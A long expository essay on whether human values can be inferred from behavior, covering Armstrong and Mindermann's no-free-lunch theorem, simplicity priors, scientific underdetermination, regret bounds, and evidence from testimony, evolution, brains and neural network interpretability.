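The chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity gives K(π, B) = K(π) + K(B | π), up to a comparatively small logarithmic term. K(B | π) is the length of the shortest program that computes the bias function given the policy as input. If that length is large, the intended pair is much more complex than the policy, and so also more complex than the degenerate pairs.

In the draft, Armstrong and Mindermann made this into a theorem. They showed that the degenerate pairs are at most 4C bits longer than the policy, where C is a constant upper limit on the bits each basic operation adds. They assumed that adding the bias function to the policy takes more than 5C bits. Recovering the policy and the bias function from the intended pair takes at most C bits, so the intended pair must be more than 4C bits longer than the policy, which makes it more complex than the degenerate pairs.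 If C is 10, for example, the assumption requires the bias function to add more than 50 bits.

The theorem depends heavily on that assumption. A conference reviewer called the assumption strong and unjustified, pointed out that C might be large, and suspected that Armstrong and Mindermann had chosen the 5 to make the proof work. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold, and found the assumption convincing after reading their explanation. The published paper has Conjecture 9 and the informal arguments instead of this theorem.

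Armstrong explained the idea to Kokotajlo with an analogy in which a photograph stands for the policy and a drawing stands for the bias function. Suppose two files are compressed as far as possible. One unpacks into the photograph and a small blank image, and the other into the same photograph and a large, detailed drawing. The file with the drawing must be bigger unless the drawing can be worked out from the photograph.

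Kokotajlo objected that this begs the question. If the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the policy, then the file containing that pair is about as small as the file for the policy alone. Armstrong granted that there might be a simple way to construct the bias function from the policy. But he thought that anyone who believed there was one needed to support that belief, and that the failure to find one so far was evidence against it.

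Kokotajlo disputes the assumption that K(B | π) is large, but not the inequality itself. The size of K(B | π) depends on what the shortest program for a person's behavior computes. Suppose the shortest program for Alice's choices scores each option for health and then lets visible food override the result. Since it already computes the scores, a few more instructions would make it print how far she falls short. But if the shortest program never computes anything like a score, the bias function requires separate code. Another participant in the exchange expected the second case, and said he would be astonished if people really had a reward function in their heads that drove their behavior.

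Armstrong's position seems more plausible, though it is far from proved. We have no reason to expect the shortest program for Alice's behavior to match human judgments about which of her acts are mistakes. If its scores contradicted the judges' verdicts in eleven unrelated cases, correcting them could easily take more than ten bits, which would cancel an advantage of 1,024 to 1. In Kokotajlo's favor, the program has to match the judges only where they agree. When they are divided, as they are over Allais's gambles, it could imply either verdict and still count as reasonable.

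### One pair among many

The same participant gave an argument that does not involve biases. If N decompositions have about the same complexity as the intended one, and there is no special reason for the intended one to be the shortest, the chance that it is the shortest is about 1/N. For a thousand decompositions, that is 0.1%.

Kokotajlo answered that being similar in complexity is not the same as being equally complex. Anyone can add a pointless twist to a theory T and get a theory T* that is nearly as short. But because T* contains T, a search that goes from shorter to longer programs finds T first. If the search did not find T first, simplicity would be useless in science as well.

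This is a good answer for rivals that have to contain the intended pair, but the sign-flipped pair doesn't have to contain it. The intended and sign-flipped readings of Alice differ only in whether her planner picks the highest or the lowest score, and in the signs of four scores. In a language with an instruction for each of the two planners, neither reading contains the other, and both may be the same length. The prior would then make them equally likely, and the helper would again have no basis for deciding whether to stock Alice's kitchen.

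Kokotajlo argued that if simplicity could not separate these two, it could not separate any theory from a version with two reversals that cancel. He assumed that simplicity works in science, so he concluded that Armstrong must be wrong. Armstrong agreed that simplicity works in science, but he concluded that inferring values must be different from doing science, because simplicity fails here.

Armstrong did not think the three degenerate pairs were much of a threat by themselves, because two bits of information exclude them. We only need to know that people want something and that they are neither always right nor always wrong about how to get it. He worried that pairs almost as bad would take their place, and that anyone who added enough information to exclude those too would end up writing out the intended pair by hand.

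One of Armstrong's critics thought that this exaggerated the work. That morning, the critic had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. If people usually do what they want, one such observation rules out a great many reward functions. Armstrong agreed that a few obvious constraints rule out many reward functions, but he did not believe that they would leave a safe one, and he wanted them stated explicitly.

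### Penalizing slow programs

Kokotajlo suspected that program length alone is the wrong measure of simplicity for minds. He imagined a universe with simple laws in which intelligent creatures evolve, simulate our universe, and write out his policy in flaming letters. A very short program might produce his behavior by running that universe until the letters appear and then reading them, but it would take an extremely long time to run. A brain has limited time to choose an action, so he suggested something like a *speed prior*, which also penalizes running time.

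Armstrong and Mindermann considered two measures of this kind:

Kt = l(p) + l(R) + log t and KT = l(p) + l(R) + t.

Here l(p) and l(R) are the lengths of the programs for the planner and the reward function, and t is the number of steps needed to run them together. Each measure uses the programs that make the total smallest.

Counting computation time seems to penalize the reading on which Alice wants exactly what she does. If the menu lists 16 dishes, the planner has to score each one by running her whole policy to see whether she would order it. Running the policy 16 times instead of once adds about log₂ 16 = 4 bits to Kt, but far more to KT, which counts every step in full.

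Armstrong and Mindermann found a shortcut, which is to let the planner read the reward function's code as well as its scores. If the code amounts to "run the policy and give 1 to whatever it selects", the planner runs the policy once and returns the answer. The reading on which Alice has no values doesn't need the shortcut, because its planner ignores the scores and takes about as long to run as the policy.

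Like Proposition 7, this shows the degenerate pairs are close to the policy in complexity, but it leaves open whether the intended pair is closer. Kokotajlo agreed that the argument would carry over to speed priors if it worked at all. He thought the intended pair might be the best under a speed prior even if it was not the shortest.

Other proposals do worse. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function allows the reading with no values, and limiting only the complexity of the planner allows the reading on which Alice wants exactly what she does. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, as some people suggested, excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it still allows a reading on which Alice has no values before noon and, after noon, wants exactly what she does. This reading splits the complexity between the planner and the reward function, and it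 is no more sensible than the excluded pairs.

### The choice of language

All these comparisons also depend on the programming language. Suppose one language needs 21 bits to express "gives in to temptation" and another has a one-bit instruction for it. A pair that uses the phrase can then be ten bits longer than a rival without it in the first language but ten bits shorter in the second, and nothing Alice does can show which language to trust.

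Armstrong thought this explains why the intended reading seems so simple. People have a *theory of mind*, an ability to work out what others believe and want. The division of behavior into values and mistakes is simple with the help of this ability but, he thought, complex without it. In effect, people already use a language that has a short instruction for temptation, and they find it hard to imagine one that does not.

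Scientists cannot derive their own language from observation either, and Manski knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He cites Sterkenburg's defense of Occam's razor, which relies instead on statistical learning theory, the mathematics of generalizing from limited data. A learner who considers only simple hypotheses is less likely to mistake an accident in the data for a pattern. This is a good reason to prefer simple theories while data are scarce, but Alice's observer already has her complete policy, so there is nothing left to generalize about. To use simplicity to identify her values, the observer would need something like Chen's principle that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws, and a reason to extend it from laws to desires.

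Economists who estimate preferences usually choose by convention among reward functions that fit the same behavior. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) calls one of these, the logarithm of people's choice probabilities, "particularly simple", although it only restates what people do. Economists can select a different one by adding a normalization. Rawat and Rust describe an assumption that amounts to one restriction for each situation. With 1,000 situations and three actions in each, it reduces the number of unknown rewards from 3,000 to 2,000.

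People seem to use simplicity when they judge one another's motives. Kokotajlo gives the example of someone who claims to care about the poor but donates little, does it conspicuously, and picks ineffective charities. To believe that this person wants to help, we need a separate excuse for each of these facts. A desire to look generous would explain all three without excuses, so many people would conclude that it is the real motive.

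Both explanations assume that the donor is fairly good at getting what he wants, which rules out a donor who wants to look stingy and keeps failing. People can use simplicity to choose between the two motives because they have already made assumptions about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that simplicity helps once those assumptions are in place. Once an observer assumes that shame is a sign that someone failed at something they wanted, it is simpler to suppose this holds for nearly all shame than to decide each case separately.

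## Scientific theories that no evidence can separate, and what depends on choosing between them

No amount of watching Alice can show whether she wants to be healthy or wants sweets. The closest comparison in science is therefore with theories that agree about every possible observation. Philosophers know of only a few convincing examples, nearly all from physics, and most physicists set the question aside and carry on with their work. Whether someone who wants to help Alice can do the same depends on whether the two hypotheses about her really are different claims, and on what happens to her if the helper picks the wrong one.

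### Velocity, particles and the shape of the universe

Isaac Newton believed that the universe as a whole is at rest, but he realized that his theory makes the same predictions if the whole universe drifts at a constant velocity. His laws of motion relate the forces on a body to changes in its velocity, and his law of gravity depends on the distances between bodies. Giving everything the same extra velocity affects neither those changes nor those distances. There is therefore a rival theory for every speed and direction, and no experiment could favor one of them. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made this example famous in 1980. It did not trouble him, because he thinks science aims only at theories that are right about what people can observe, and all of these theories are equally right about that.

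In standard quantum mechanics, an electron usually has no definite position until somebody measures it. In physicist David Bohm's 1952 theory, it always has one, and the measurement only reveals it. Both theories give the same probabilities for where the electron will turn up in all ordinary circumstances. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, notes that they are not strictly equivalent, because Bohm's theory leaves a minute chance of an observable difference. Bohm compared this to the chance that a kettle on a fire will freeze instead of boiling. There are other accounts of quantum mechanics, and Tulodziecki, in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, lists them among the present-day cases where philosophers have argued that the evidence cannot decide.

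One example is the shape of the universe. Einstein's theory of gravity, general relativity, allows universes of many overall shapes. Nothing travels faster than light, so people can observe only events whose light has had time to reach them. Manchak (2009), in *Can we know the global structure of spacetime?*, proved that the overall shape would stay unknown even if observers at every place and time could pool everything they saw.

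*The Universe Is Unknowable From Within It* (Manchak, 2025) sketches the proof in plain language. It starts with any universe A that nobody can see in full from a single place and time. We can use wormholes to join infinitely many copies of A into a chain, B, with each wormhole placed where a particular observer could not see it. For every view that an observer in A can have, there is a place in B with exactly the same view, so nobody in A can tell whether she lives in A or B. Assuming that the laws of physics are the same everywhere does not help her tell, because the wormholes change only how regions connect, and B obeys every local law that A obeys.

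Norton (2009), in *The Inductive Significance of Observationally Indistinguishable Spacetimes*, compares the observers to ants that can each survey 10,000 square feet of paper, and so cannot tell an infinite flat sheet from one rolled into a cylinder a mile around. Norton regards A and B as possible universes within general relativity, not as rival theories. He also thinks that ordinary induction favors A, because nobody has seen such a wormhole. But this induction makes him uncomfortable, because it is hard to see what justifies preferring one shape. General relativity gives no probabilities for the shapes it allows, unlike quantum theory, which gives the probability that a radioactive atom will decay within an hour. Fano and Cinti (2021), in *Careful with Those Scissors, Eugene! Against the Observational Indistinguishability of Spacetimes*, object that the universes Manchak constructs are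 not physically reasonable. Manchak accepts that they are artificial, but answers that they are still counterexamples to the claim that all possible observations would settle the shape.

The pooled observations of everyone in A correspond well to Alice's complete policy, but the tie is harder to break in Alice's case. Someone in B who traveled through a wormhole would learn that they were not in A. But if Alice's values and planner really were the sign-flipped ones, nobody watching her would ever see anything that revealed it.

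### Two ways out of a tie

In 1991 the philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that such ties between theories threaten science much less than people had supposed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they pointed out that two theories that agree about everything observable today may later make different observable predictions. New instruments let people observe more. Theories also yield predictions only with the help of other assumptions, as Duhem stressed, and those assumptions change as science advances.

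Norton remarks that people could have used Bohm's kettle comparison to dismiss any observable difference between ordinary thermodynamics and the theory that heat is the motion of molecules. But physicists did find a difference when they looked at better cases, such as tiny grains jittering in water.

One standard reply is to count the other assumptions as part of the theory and ask whether the combination has a rival. Another is that a theory may always have some rival, even if not always the same one.

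Laudan and Leplin's argument helps Alice's observers less than it helps physicists. Her policy already includes what she would do in every situation, so a better instrument for watching her behavior would add nothing. New evidence would have to come from something other than her behavior, such as the state of her brain.

Their other argument was that a theory's support does not come only from its own observable consequences. A black crow is evidence that the next crow will be black, although neither fact follows from the other. Conversely, a theory's consequences can be true without supporting it. Suppose someone holds that reading scripture brings on puberty in boys. This theory implies that boys who read scripture will reach puberty, and they do, but nobody counts this as evidence for it. Two theories can therefore have the same observable consequences and unequal support, for instance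 because one of them follows from a more general theory that other evidence supports.

Norton gives the example of a geologist who thinks that the world began in 4004 BC with its fossils already in the ground. This geologist and an ordinary one expect to dig up the same things. But ordinary geologists can use the details of the fossils to date particular eras, while nothing in the fossils supports a creation in 4004 BC over one in 8008 BC or last week.

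Laudan and Leplin's argument could support the intended reading of Alice, since if people generally want to be healthy, she probably does too. But it helps only if the general theory has support from something other than what people do. Most of the evidence about people in general is also behavior, and all of that behavior would be the same if everyone's signs were flipped.

### Rivals that only rewrite a theory

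Kyle Stanford is suspicious of rival theories that anyone can produce by following a recipe. Some recipes work on any theory T. One can suppose that T holds only while somebody is looking, as in McGinn's example about space, or that powerful beings are making T seem true. In *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, Stanford (2001) dismisses such rivals as "familiar philosophical chestnuts". They amount to Descartes's idea that an evil demon might be deceiving him about everything, which is as much a problem for the belief that there is milk in the refrigerator as for the belief in electrons.

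Other recipes start from one particular theory and add a claim that no evidence could bear on if the theory is true. In Newton's physics, the velocity of the whole universe is one such claim. Stanford proposes leaving it out, since the rest of the theory does not need it. Someone who believed in the wrong velocity would still have been right about nearly everything else. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* warn that there is no general guarantee that a theory can be restated without its surplus claims.

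Norton argues more broadly for suspicion of such examples. If a proof that two theories are observationally equivalent is short enough for a journal article, it must rely on a close similarity between them, so nobody can rule out that they are one theory in two notations. Quine's example was to swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout physics, which changes every sentence about either without changing what the theory claims about the world. In a less trivial case, the physicist Hendrik Lorentz maintained long after 1905 that there was a true state of rest, although his theory and Einstein's agreed about everything observable. Most physicists decided that his state of rest corresponded to nothing in the world, and that without it the two theories were the same.

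By this standard, Alice's rival readings look very suspicious, because the proof of Theorem 1 takes two lines and anyone can produce the sign-flipped reading by writing two minus signs.

Suspicion is justified for the reading in which Alice has no values. Its planner ignores the scores, so they have no effect on what she does, just as the velocity of Newton's universe has no effect on what we observe. Stanford would leave the scores out, and only a list of what Alice does would remain. The reading in which she wants exactly what she does is not much better, because its scores only copy that list. In the intended reading, the scores do affect what she does. If we keep that reading's planner and change the scores at the shop, Alice buys the sweets.

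The sign-flipped reading is harder to dismiss, because the scores make just as much difference in it. Whether it merely rewrites the intended reading depends on what the scores mean. Suppose someone described Alice by giving low scores to what she wants, as in golf, where a low score is good. All the signs would be reversed and the planner would look for the lowest score, but the description would still say that Alice wants to be healthy. The equation p(R) = π doesn't require high scores to be good ones. If low scores are the good ones in the sign-flipped pair, the two pairs differ only in wording, like physics before and after swapping the words "electron" and "molecule".

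But Armstrong and Mindermann's reward function represents what a person values, and a helper who adopts it tries to raise her score on it. One reading therefore implies that Alice wants to leave the shop without sweets, and the other implies that she wants to buy them. Tulodziecki stresses that genuine rivals must be logically incompatible, since otherwise they could be variants of each other, and these two readings meet that requirement.

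Stanford's remedy does not work on them either. Physicists can leave out the velocity of the universe and keep everything they wanted from Newton's theory. An observer who leaves out the claims about what Alice wants can still predict her from her policy, but a helper would have no goal to work toward. An observer who believes the wrong reading is mistaken about everything she wants, even though that reading fits everything she does.

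### When the choice changes a decision

For people who only want to predict Alice's behavior, or even to manipulate it, it doesn't matter if they choose the wrong one of the five readings. A restaurant owner deciding how many desserts to prepare gets the same number from all five. An advertiser who wants to sell her more dessert can use the photographs, because they work on every reading.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, provide a test for when ambiguity of this kind is harmless. Let f(R) be the evidence that a reward function R would produce, and let g(R) be whatever somebody wants to work out from R. The ambiguity does no harm if, for every pair of reward functions,

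f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Ambiguity is harmless when reward functions that produce the same evidence also give the same answer. Skalse and colleagues assumed an observer who knows how the agent turns rewards into behavior, but one can apply the same test to pairs of planner and reward function. For the restaurant owner, f and g are both Alice's policy, so the condition holds automatically. For someone who wants to help her, g is the most helpful action. The ambiguity is then harmful, because the intended and sign-flipped pairs have the same f but opposite values of g.

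Newton's universe passes the test for every practical purpose. An engineer designing a bridge gets the same answer whichever way the universe is drifting. There is a general reason for this. In the usual account of rational choice, the value of an action *a* is

Σₒ P(o | a) U(o),

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* if somebody takes the action, and U(o) is how good that outcome would be. Theories that agree about every possible observation give the same probability to every observable outcome. If the engineer cares only about such outcomes, for example whether the bridge stands, then switching theories cannot change the decision. Alice's rival readings agree about the probabilities too. They disagree about U, because a helper takes U from her.

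The shape of the universe is a less clear-cut case. A traveler would want to know whether there is a wormhole ahead, but if the answer affects her journey, she can find out by going there.

Unobservable differences can matter outside the study of values too. Imagine two drugs for surgery. One prevents pain, and the other paralyzes patients and then erases their memory of the operation. Patients could behave the same way on either drug, but any patient would care which one they got. Choosing between theories of what a drug does matters a great deal here, as the choice does with Alice, because the theories differ about something in a person's mind that we care about for its own sake.

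### How much an assistant can lose

Suppose Alice is about to sit down in the restaurant and has an assistant who can either hide the menu or order dessert for her. The scores are based on the intended reading and on the same reading with the sign flipped.

| What the assistant does | Score if she wants to be healthy | Score if she wants sweets | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the menu | +1 | −1 | 2 |
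| Orders dessert for her | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0 on average | 0 on average | 1 on average |

The coin gives the best guarantee, as with the sweets in Alice's kitchen. If the assistant hides the menu with probability *q*, the expected regret is 2(1 − q) on the first reading and 2q on the second. These add up to 2 for any *q*, so at least one of them is 1 or more.

Leaving Alice alone is no safer than ordering the dessert for her. She would take the menu, see the photographs and order it herself, so the scores are the same. Armstrong and Mindermann make a related point about a machine that might override people's preferences. Their framework has no natural default, so failing to correct a person's mistakes counts against the machine in the same way as causing them.

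Armstrong and Mindermann's bound of half the worst possible regret comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines whose reward signals might be wrong. In one example, a household robot stands in the shower, where water short-circuits its sensor so that it registers the maximum reward. The robot cannot tell whether showering really deserves the maximum reward or the sensor is broken. If it bakes cakes instead, it has the same doubt about the reward for cakes.

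The bound holds if the true reward and the error in the signal could be anything. The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse, as the table does. Suppose that under some reward function the best possible strategy earns M, the worst earns m, and the machine's strategy earns G. The machine's regret is then M − G. If every score is reversed, the best total is −m and the machine earns −G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add to M − m, so one of them must be at least half of that. Applying this to the reward function with the largest gap between M and m gives the theorem. In Alice's case M is 1 and m is −1, so the bound is 1, which the coin achieves.

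Armstrong and Mindermann carried this over to human values by treating a person's behavior as the unreliable signal. In their notation, for any policy π that a helper might follow,

max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′,R} Reg(π′, R).

The left side is the helper's regret if the true reward function is the least favorable one. The right side is half the greatest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. They also describe the potential regret as "near-maximal". That is fair for a helper who picks one reading and acts on it, since the opposite reading would then give the full regret of 2. A cautious helper can sometimes do better, as in the coin example.

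The theorem applies even if Alice's observers consider only two opposed candidates for her values, rather than every imaginable one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a minimal example with two places, where one candidate reward function rewards only being in the first and the other rewards only being in the second. No strategy has a better worst case than alternating between the two places, which loses half the attainable value whichever candidate is right.

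This warning concerns only the worst case, so it is weaker than it may sound. If an assistant is 90% confident in the intended reading, hiding the menu has an expected regret of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, compared with 1.8 for ordering the dessert. Most people would readily hide the menu. But the 90% confidence has to come from something other than her behavior.

Everitt and colleagues do not find their result surprising, because a signal that may be wrong in any way has no connection with the true reward. They take the theorem as a reason to specify how the two are related, for example by assuming that the signal is accurate in the laboratory and wrong in only a limited number of other places. For Alice, this would mean naming some situations in which she reliably does what she wants. Such an assumption may not be enough by itself, since they also prove that some machines that reason by Bayes' rule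 can still do almost as badly as possible under assumptions of this kind.

### Opposite treatments from the same records

High stakes alone do not distinguish Alice's case from science. In medicine and the social sciences, two theories often fit all the data but support opposite actions. The usual cause is *confounding*, in which an unrecorded factor affects both what people do and what happens to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of children who play violent video games and are aggressive in the playground. The games may make them aggressive, or aggressive children may like such games, or bullying may cause both. A parent who thinks the games cause the aggression has a reason to take them away that a parent who blames bullying does not have.

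Two explanations of the same hospital records can even disagree about whether a drug helps or harms patients. Suppose 40 of the 100 patients who received a drug recovered, compared with 60 of the 100 who did not. One explanation is that the two groups were alike and the drug lowered the chance of recovery from 60% to 40%. Another is that doctors gave the drug mainly to the sickest patients and it helped them, as in this table.

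| | Severe cases | Mild cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the drug | 24 of 80 recovered (30%) | 16 of 20 recovered (80%) | 40 of 100 |
| Did not receive it | 4 of 20 recovered (20%) | 56 of 80 recovered (70%) | 60 of 100 |

If nobody recorded how ill the patients were, only the totals are available, and they fit both explanations. More records of this kind from the same hospital would not help to choose between them. Choosing the wrong explanation would hurt patients. A doctor who believes that the drug is harmful will withhold it, and one who believes the second explanation will prescribe it, because on that explanation it raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points in both severe and mild cases.

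An experiment can show whether the drug is helpful or harmful. Researchers take new patients from the same population, half of them severe cases, and toss a coin to decide who gets the drug. As Norton explains, the treatment is then the only systematic difference between the two groups, so a difference in recovery is evidence only about the drug. If the drug is harmful, about 40% of those who take it will recover, compared with 60% of the others. If it is helpful, about 55% will, compared with 45% of the others. Sometimes the experiment would be unethical, as when it would mean bullying a random half of a school's students, but the theories still predict different results.

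Alice's assistant could run a trial of the same design, tossing a coin each evening to decide whether to hide the menu. Both readings predict that she would order dessert on the evenings with a menu and eat none on the others. Doctors agree that recovery is good and run a trial to find out which treatment produces more of it. The assistant already knows that showing the menu leads to more dessert, and needs to find out whether Alice is better off eating it.

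## Whether words, brains and evolution supply the missing evidence

The obvious way to find out whether Alice is better off eating the dessert is to ask her. If she says that she wants to be healthy but gives in to the photographs, most people would accept that answer. We can't ask a drug or a planet such a question, so we may have a kind of evidence about values that physicists lack about laws. One participant in the exchange with Kokotajlo thought Armstrong and Mindermann had left this evidence out.

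### What people say about themselves

This critic accepted Theorem 1 but called it the wrong theorem, because it concerns the pairs of planner and reward function that fit a person's behavior. We want a pair that fits everything we have observed, including remarks such as "I'd be at the gym now if I were more sensible." Someone who says this is telling us where their behavior departs from their values, so the remark is about how to divide behavior into planner and reward. If we believe it, the speaker has values and does not always act on them, which rules out the degenerate readings. The critic saw no parallel in physics, where no observation comes labeled as due to the laws or to the initial conditions.

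Kokotajlo agreed that this was an important difference. It weakens his analogy between values and physics, but it does so by making values look easier to discover than physical laws.

Armstrong replied that a statement is just another act. Alice's policy includes everything she would say, so Theorem 1 applies to what she says as well as what she eats. An observer can learn about her values from her statements only by assuming something about when people are sincere and when they are right about themselves.

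Alice's words are consistent with all three readings. On the intended reading, she wants to be healthy, wants to say so, and says so. On the sign-flipped reading, she wants sweets and wants to admit it, but she does the opposite of what she wants when she talks, just as she does at the shop. If she has no values, she produces the same words as a recording would.

The strength of Alice's testimony as evidence depends on what the observer already believes about speakers. Suppose the observer starts with even odds between "Alice wants to be healthy" and "Alice wants sweets", and is sure that people answer such questions correctly 90% of the time. Her answer that she wants to be healthy then raises the odds in favor of health to 9 to 1. If the observer instead sees a 10% chance that people get such answers backward, and so are wrong 90% of the time, the probability of her answer is 0.9 × 0.9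 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 if she wants to be healthy and 0.18 if she wants sweets. The odds then rise to only about 4.6 to 1. If the observer thinks people are equally likely to be right 90% of the time or wrong 90% of the time, her answer doesn't change the odds at all.

All testimony requires some trust. A traveler who asks a stranger the way to the station assumes that the stranger knows it and isn't lying, but the traveler can check by walking there. An observer can check much of what Alice says in the same way, such as where she left her keys or whether she will skip lunch tomorrow. If she is right about nearly all of these things, the observer could reasonably trust what she says about her desires too. This is ordinary induction, and it is the best support for the critic's position.

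The argument is weakest where it extends from keys to motives, because people can be much less reliable about their motives. Kokotajlo's donor, who gives in order to look generous, has good reason to say that he cares about the poor, and he may believe it. The observer also has to know what Alice's words mean, but Massey's reversed translation manual fits everything a speaker says.

Still, "people are usually right about what they want" assumes much less than a full account of human biases. The critic expected this assumption to work only up to a point, in situations like those people have already met. Theorem 1 is right about behavior, including speech, but it doesn't measure how much an observer has to assume to make speech informative.

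### What evolution can add

The critic conceded that for a mind picked at random from all possible minds, the simplest explanation of its behavior might be a degenerate one. But an alien from our universe would be different, because we could use what we know about how it probably evolved.

Alice's ancestors lived in places where hunger, fire and loneliness were dangerous, but this doesn't prove that she wants to avoid them either. Natural selection acts on what animals do. An ancestor who longed to be eaten by leopards but always ran away by mistake would have left as many descendants as one who wanted to live, provided the two behaved identically in every situation.

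Selection can still favor brains that use less energy, and a brain that worked out what it wanted and then did the opposite might waste energy. That is evidence against one mechanism that would fit the sign-flipped reading, but a brain can also fit that reading by choosing the option it scores lowest, without reversing anything.

Evolution doesn't settle the milder dispute about the dessert either. Sugar was scarce for most of human history, and a strong appetite for it was useful, which may explain why the photographs work on Alice. But two people who agree about every event in her ancestry could still draw different conclusions. One could conclude that her craving is a leftover from another environment and a mistake in this one, and the other that sweets are among the oldest things humans want.

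Evolutionary history is more useful to someone who already has a theory of what desires are. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but biologists say that its function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals have hearts. Some philosophers similarly hold that a state is a desire for food if animals have states of that kind because those states led their ancestors to food. This rules out the ancestor who longed for leopards, because a state that exists because it made animals flee from leopards is a fear of them. Evolutionary history settles the question here, but only if we accept this definition of desire, which didn't come from studying that history.

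### Armstrong's three levels of access

Brains seem more promising, because two people with the same policy could have different brains. Armstrong distinguished three levels at which someone might know an agent.

| Level | What the observer knows | What the observer still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | What the agent does in every situation | How the agent produces that behavior |
| White-box | The mechanism as well, step by step | Which parts of the mechanism are beliefs, preferences or errors |
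| Structured white-box | Also which parts are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions | Nothing about the agent's values, if the labels are right |

Someone has complete black-box access to a robot if they can put it into any environment and watch it. They have white-box access if they can run its program one step at a time, even if every name in the program is a random string of letters. If the parts have meaningful names, the access is structured white-box access. Armstrong thinks people have a mixture of black-box and structured white-box access to one another. If a speaker freezes on stage, for example, the audience sees the behavior and recognizes the fear behind it.

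Complete access at one level doesn't give knowledge of the next. Many mechanisms can produce the same behavior, so knowing all of a system's inputs and outputs doesn't identify its mechanism. Engineers who infer mechanisms from behavior often choose a model that suits their purpose. A straight line may be good enough for a rough forecast but useless for calibrating a particle detector. Armstrong thinks a preference for simplicity works well for inferring mechanisms from behavior, as it does in the rest of science.

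He thinks it fails at the next step, when we label the parts of the mechanism. Suppose a machine has two modules that both receive information from its sensors and send signals to a third, which chooses an action. We can call the first module "beliefs" and the second "preferences", or the other way around, without changing the wiring diagram. We can also treat the first two as wires and say that the third does all the processing. This resembles the reading on which Alice has no values, and it is simpler than either labeling because we don't have to specify where the modules begin and end.

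Armstrong proposes adding requirements for what counts as a preference. For instance, preferences should change more slowly than beliefs, and a sudden change in them should usually accompany a personal crisis. With enough such requirements, perhaps only real preferences would qualify. But people have to supply the requirements, since observation reveals only the mechanism. He describes an optimistic scenario, in which a few requirements plausibly divide a brain into beliefs, preferences and biases, and a pessimistic one, in which these are so entangled that even many examples would not separate them.

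Alice's observers would still learn a lot from white-box access. Imagine that a scan of her brain finds a group of cells that responds more strongly to healthy options than to sweets. When no food is in view, she takes the option with the strongest response. When food is in view, a second circuit becomes active and she takes the food. These findings would count against two readings that behavior alone could never count against. An observer would have good reason to reject the reading on which she has no values, because the cells give each option something like a score, and the scores affect what she does. The reading on which she wants exactly what she does would also be less plausible, because the scan shows one process overriding another.

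The scan doesn't rule out the sign-flipped reading. Its supporter would say that the cells respond most strongly to what Alice most wants to avoid, and that she goes to it anyway. The wiring shows that the strongest response determines what she does, but not whether that response is desire or dread. A neuroscientist could check whether the same cells are active when she smiles or says she is enjoying herself. That would be evidence only for someone who assumed that people smile when they get what they want.

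### Preferences that are nowhere in the machine

The scan example also assumed that preferences correspond to identifiable parts. Another researcher objected to Armstrong that none of a robot's parts need correspond to its preferences, which might be some function f(a, b, c, …) of its internal settings that only onlookers ever calculate. Similarly, the average height of a city's residents is a fact about the city, but it need not be stored anywhere in it.

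Finding a part that calculates preferences would not settle the question either. The same researcher pointed out that one can always write a program that works out "preferences" and then immediately deletes the result. The robot would behave exactly as it would without the calculation.

Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting the robot. Its programmer might label the parts one way, and someone else might find another labeling clearer or more useful. But Armstrong thought one labeling might turn out to be natural once people had put some effort into defining preferences.

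A third participant argued that preferences are natural because they make behavior easier to describe. An observer who describes hockey players as pushing the puck to the left has to start again when the teams change ends for the second period, while the description that they want to get it into the other team's goal still holds. Other intelligent observers, including machines, should therefore find the idea of preferences useful. Armstrong replied that such observers might lack a human theory of mind, but he thought the question worth investigating empirically.

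The hockey example is good evidence that a team is organized around the goals, which is more than the reading with no values allows. But it doesn't show that the players want to score, because a team that always tried to lose and failed would also change direction in the second period.

### Several explanations of one network

Artificial neural networks provide the best test of what white-box access can do. Researchers can read every number inside a network and change any of them to see what happens. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to use this information to work out what algorithm a network uses.

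In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested whether such explanations are unique. They trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They tried two common strategies: finding a part of the network that reproduces its behavior and then interpreting that part, or starting with an algorithm and looking for a place in the network that carries it out. Neither gave a unique answer. With the first, different parts of a network could reproduce the same behavior, and a single part could have several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms could fit the same network, and a single algorithm could fit it in several places.

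A toy network with two inputs shows how one part can have several interpretations. Neuron A is active if at least one input is on. Neuron B is active if both are on. The output neuron is active if A is active and B is not, so it detects when exactly one input is on.

| Inputs that are on | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| One | Active | Inactive | Active |
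| Both | Active | Active | Inactive |

We could say that B signals "both are on" by being active, and that the output neuron requires this signal to be absent. Or we could say that B signals "they are not both on" by being inactive, and that the output neuron requires this signal to be present. The same choice exists for A, so the network has four interpretations. Ten such neurons would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

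Interfering with the network doesn't help us choose between the four interpretations. If we turn both inputs on and force B to be inactive, the output neuron becomes active, as all four predict. This resembles the sign-flipped pair, because reversing both what a signal means and how the next neuron uses it leaves everything else the same.

These four interpretations plainly describe one mechanism in different words, so they are no cause for concern. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be enough for some purposes if it lets people predict and control the network. Some of their other findings, such as different algorithms that fit the same network, are harder to dismiss as differences in wording. Even when researchers can see everything in a network, they need a standard for what counts as *the* explanation of it.

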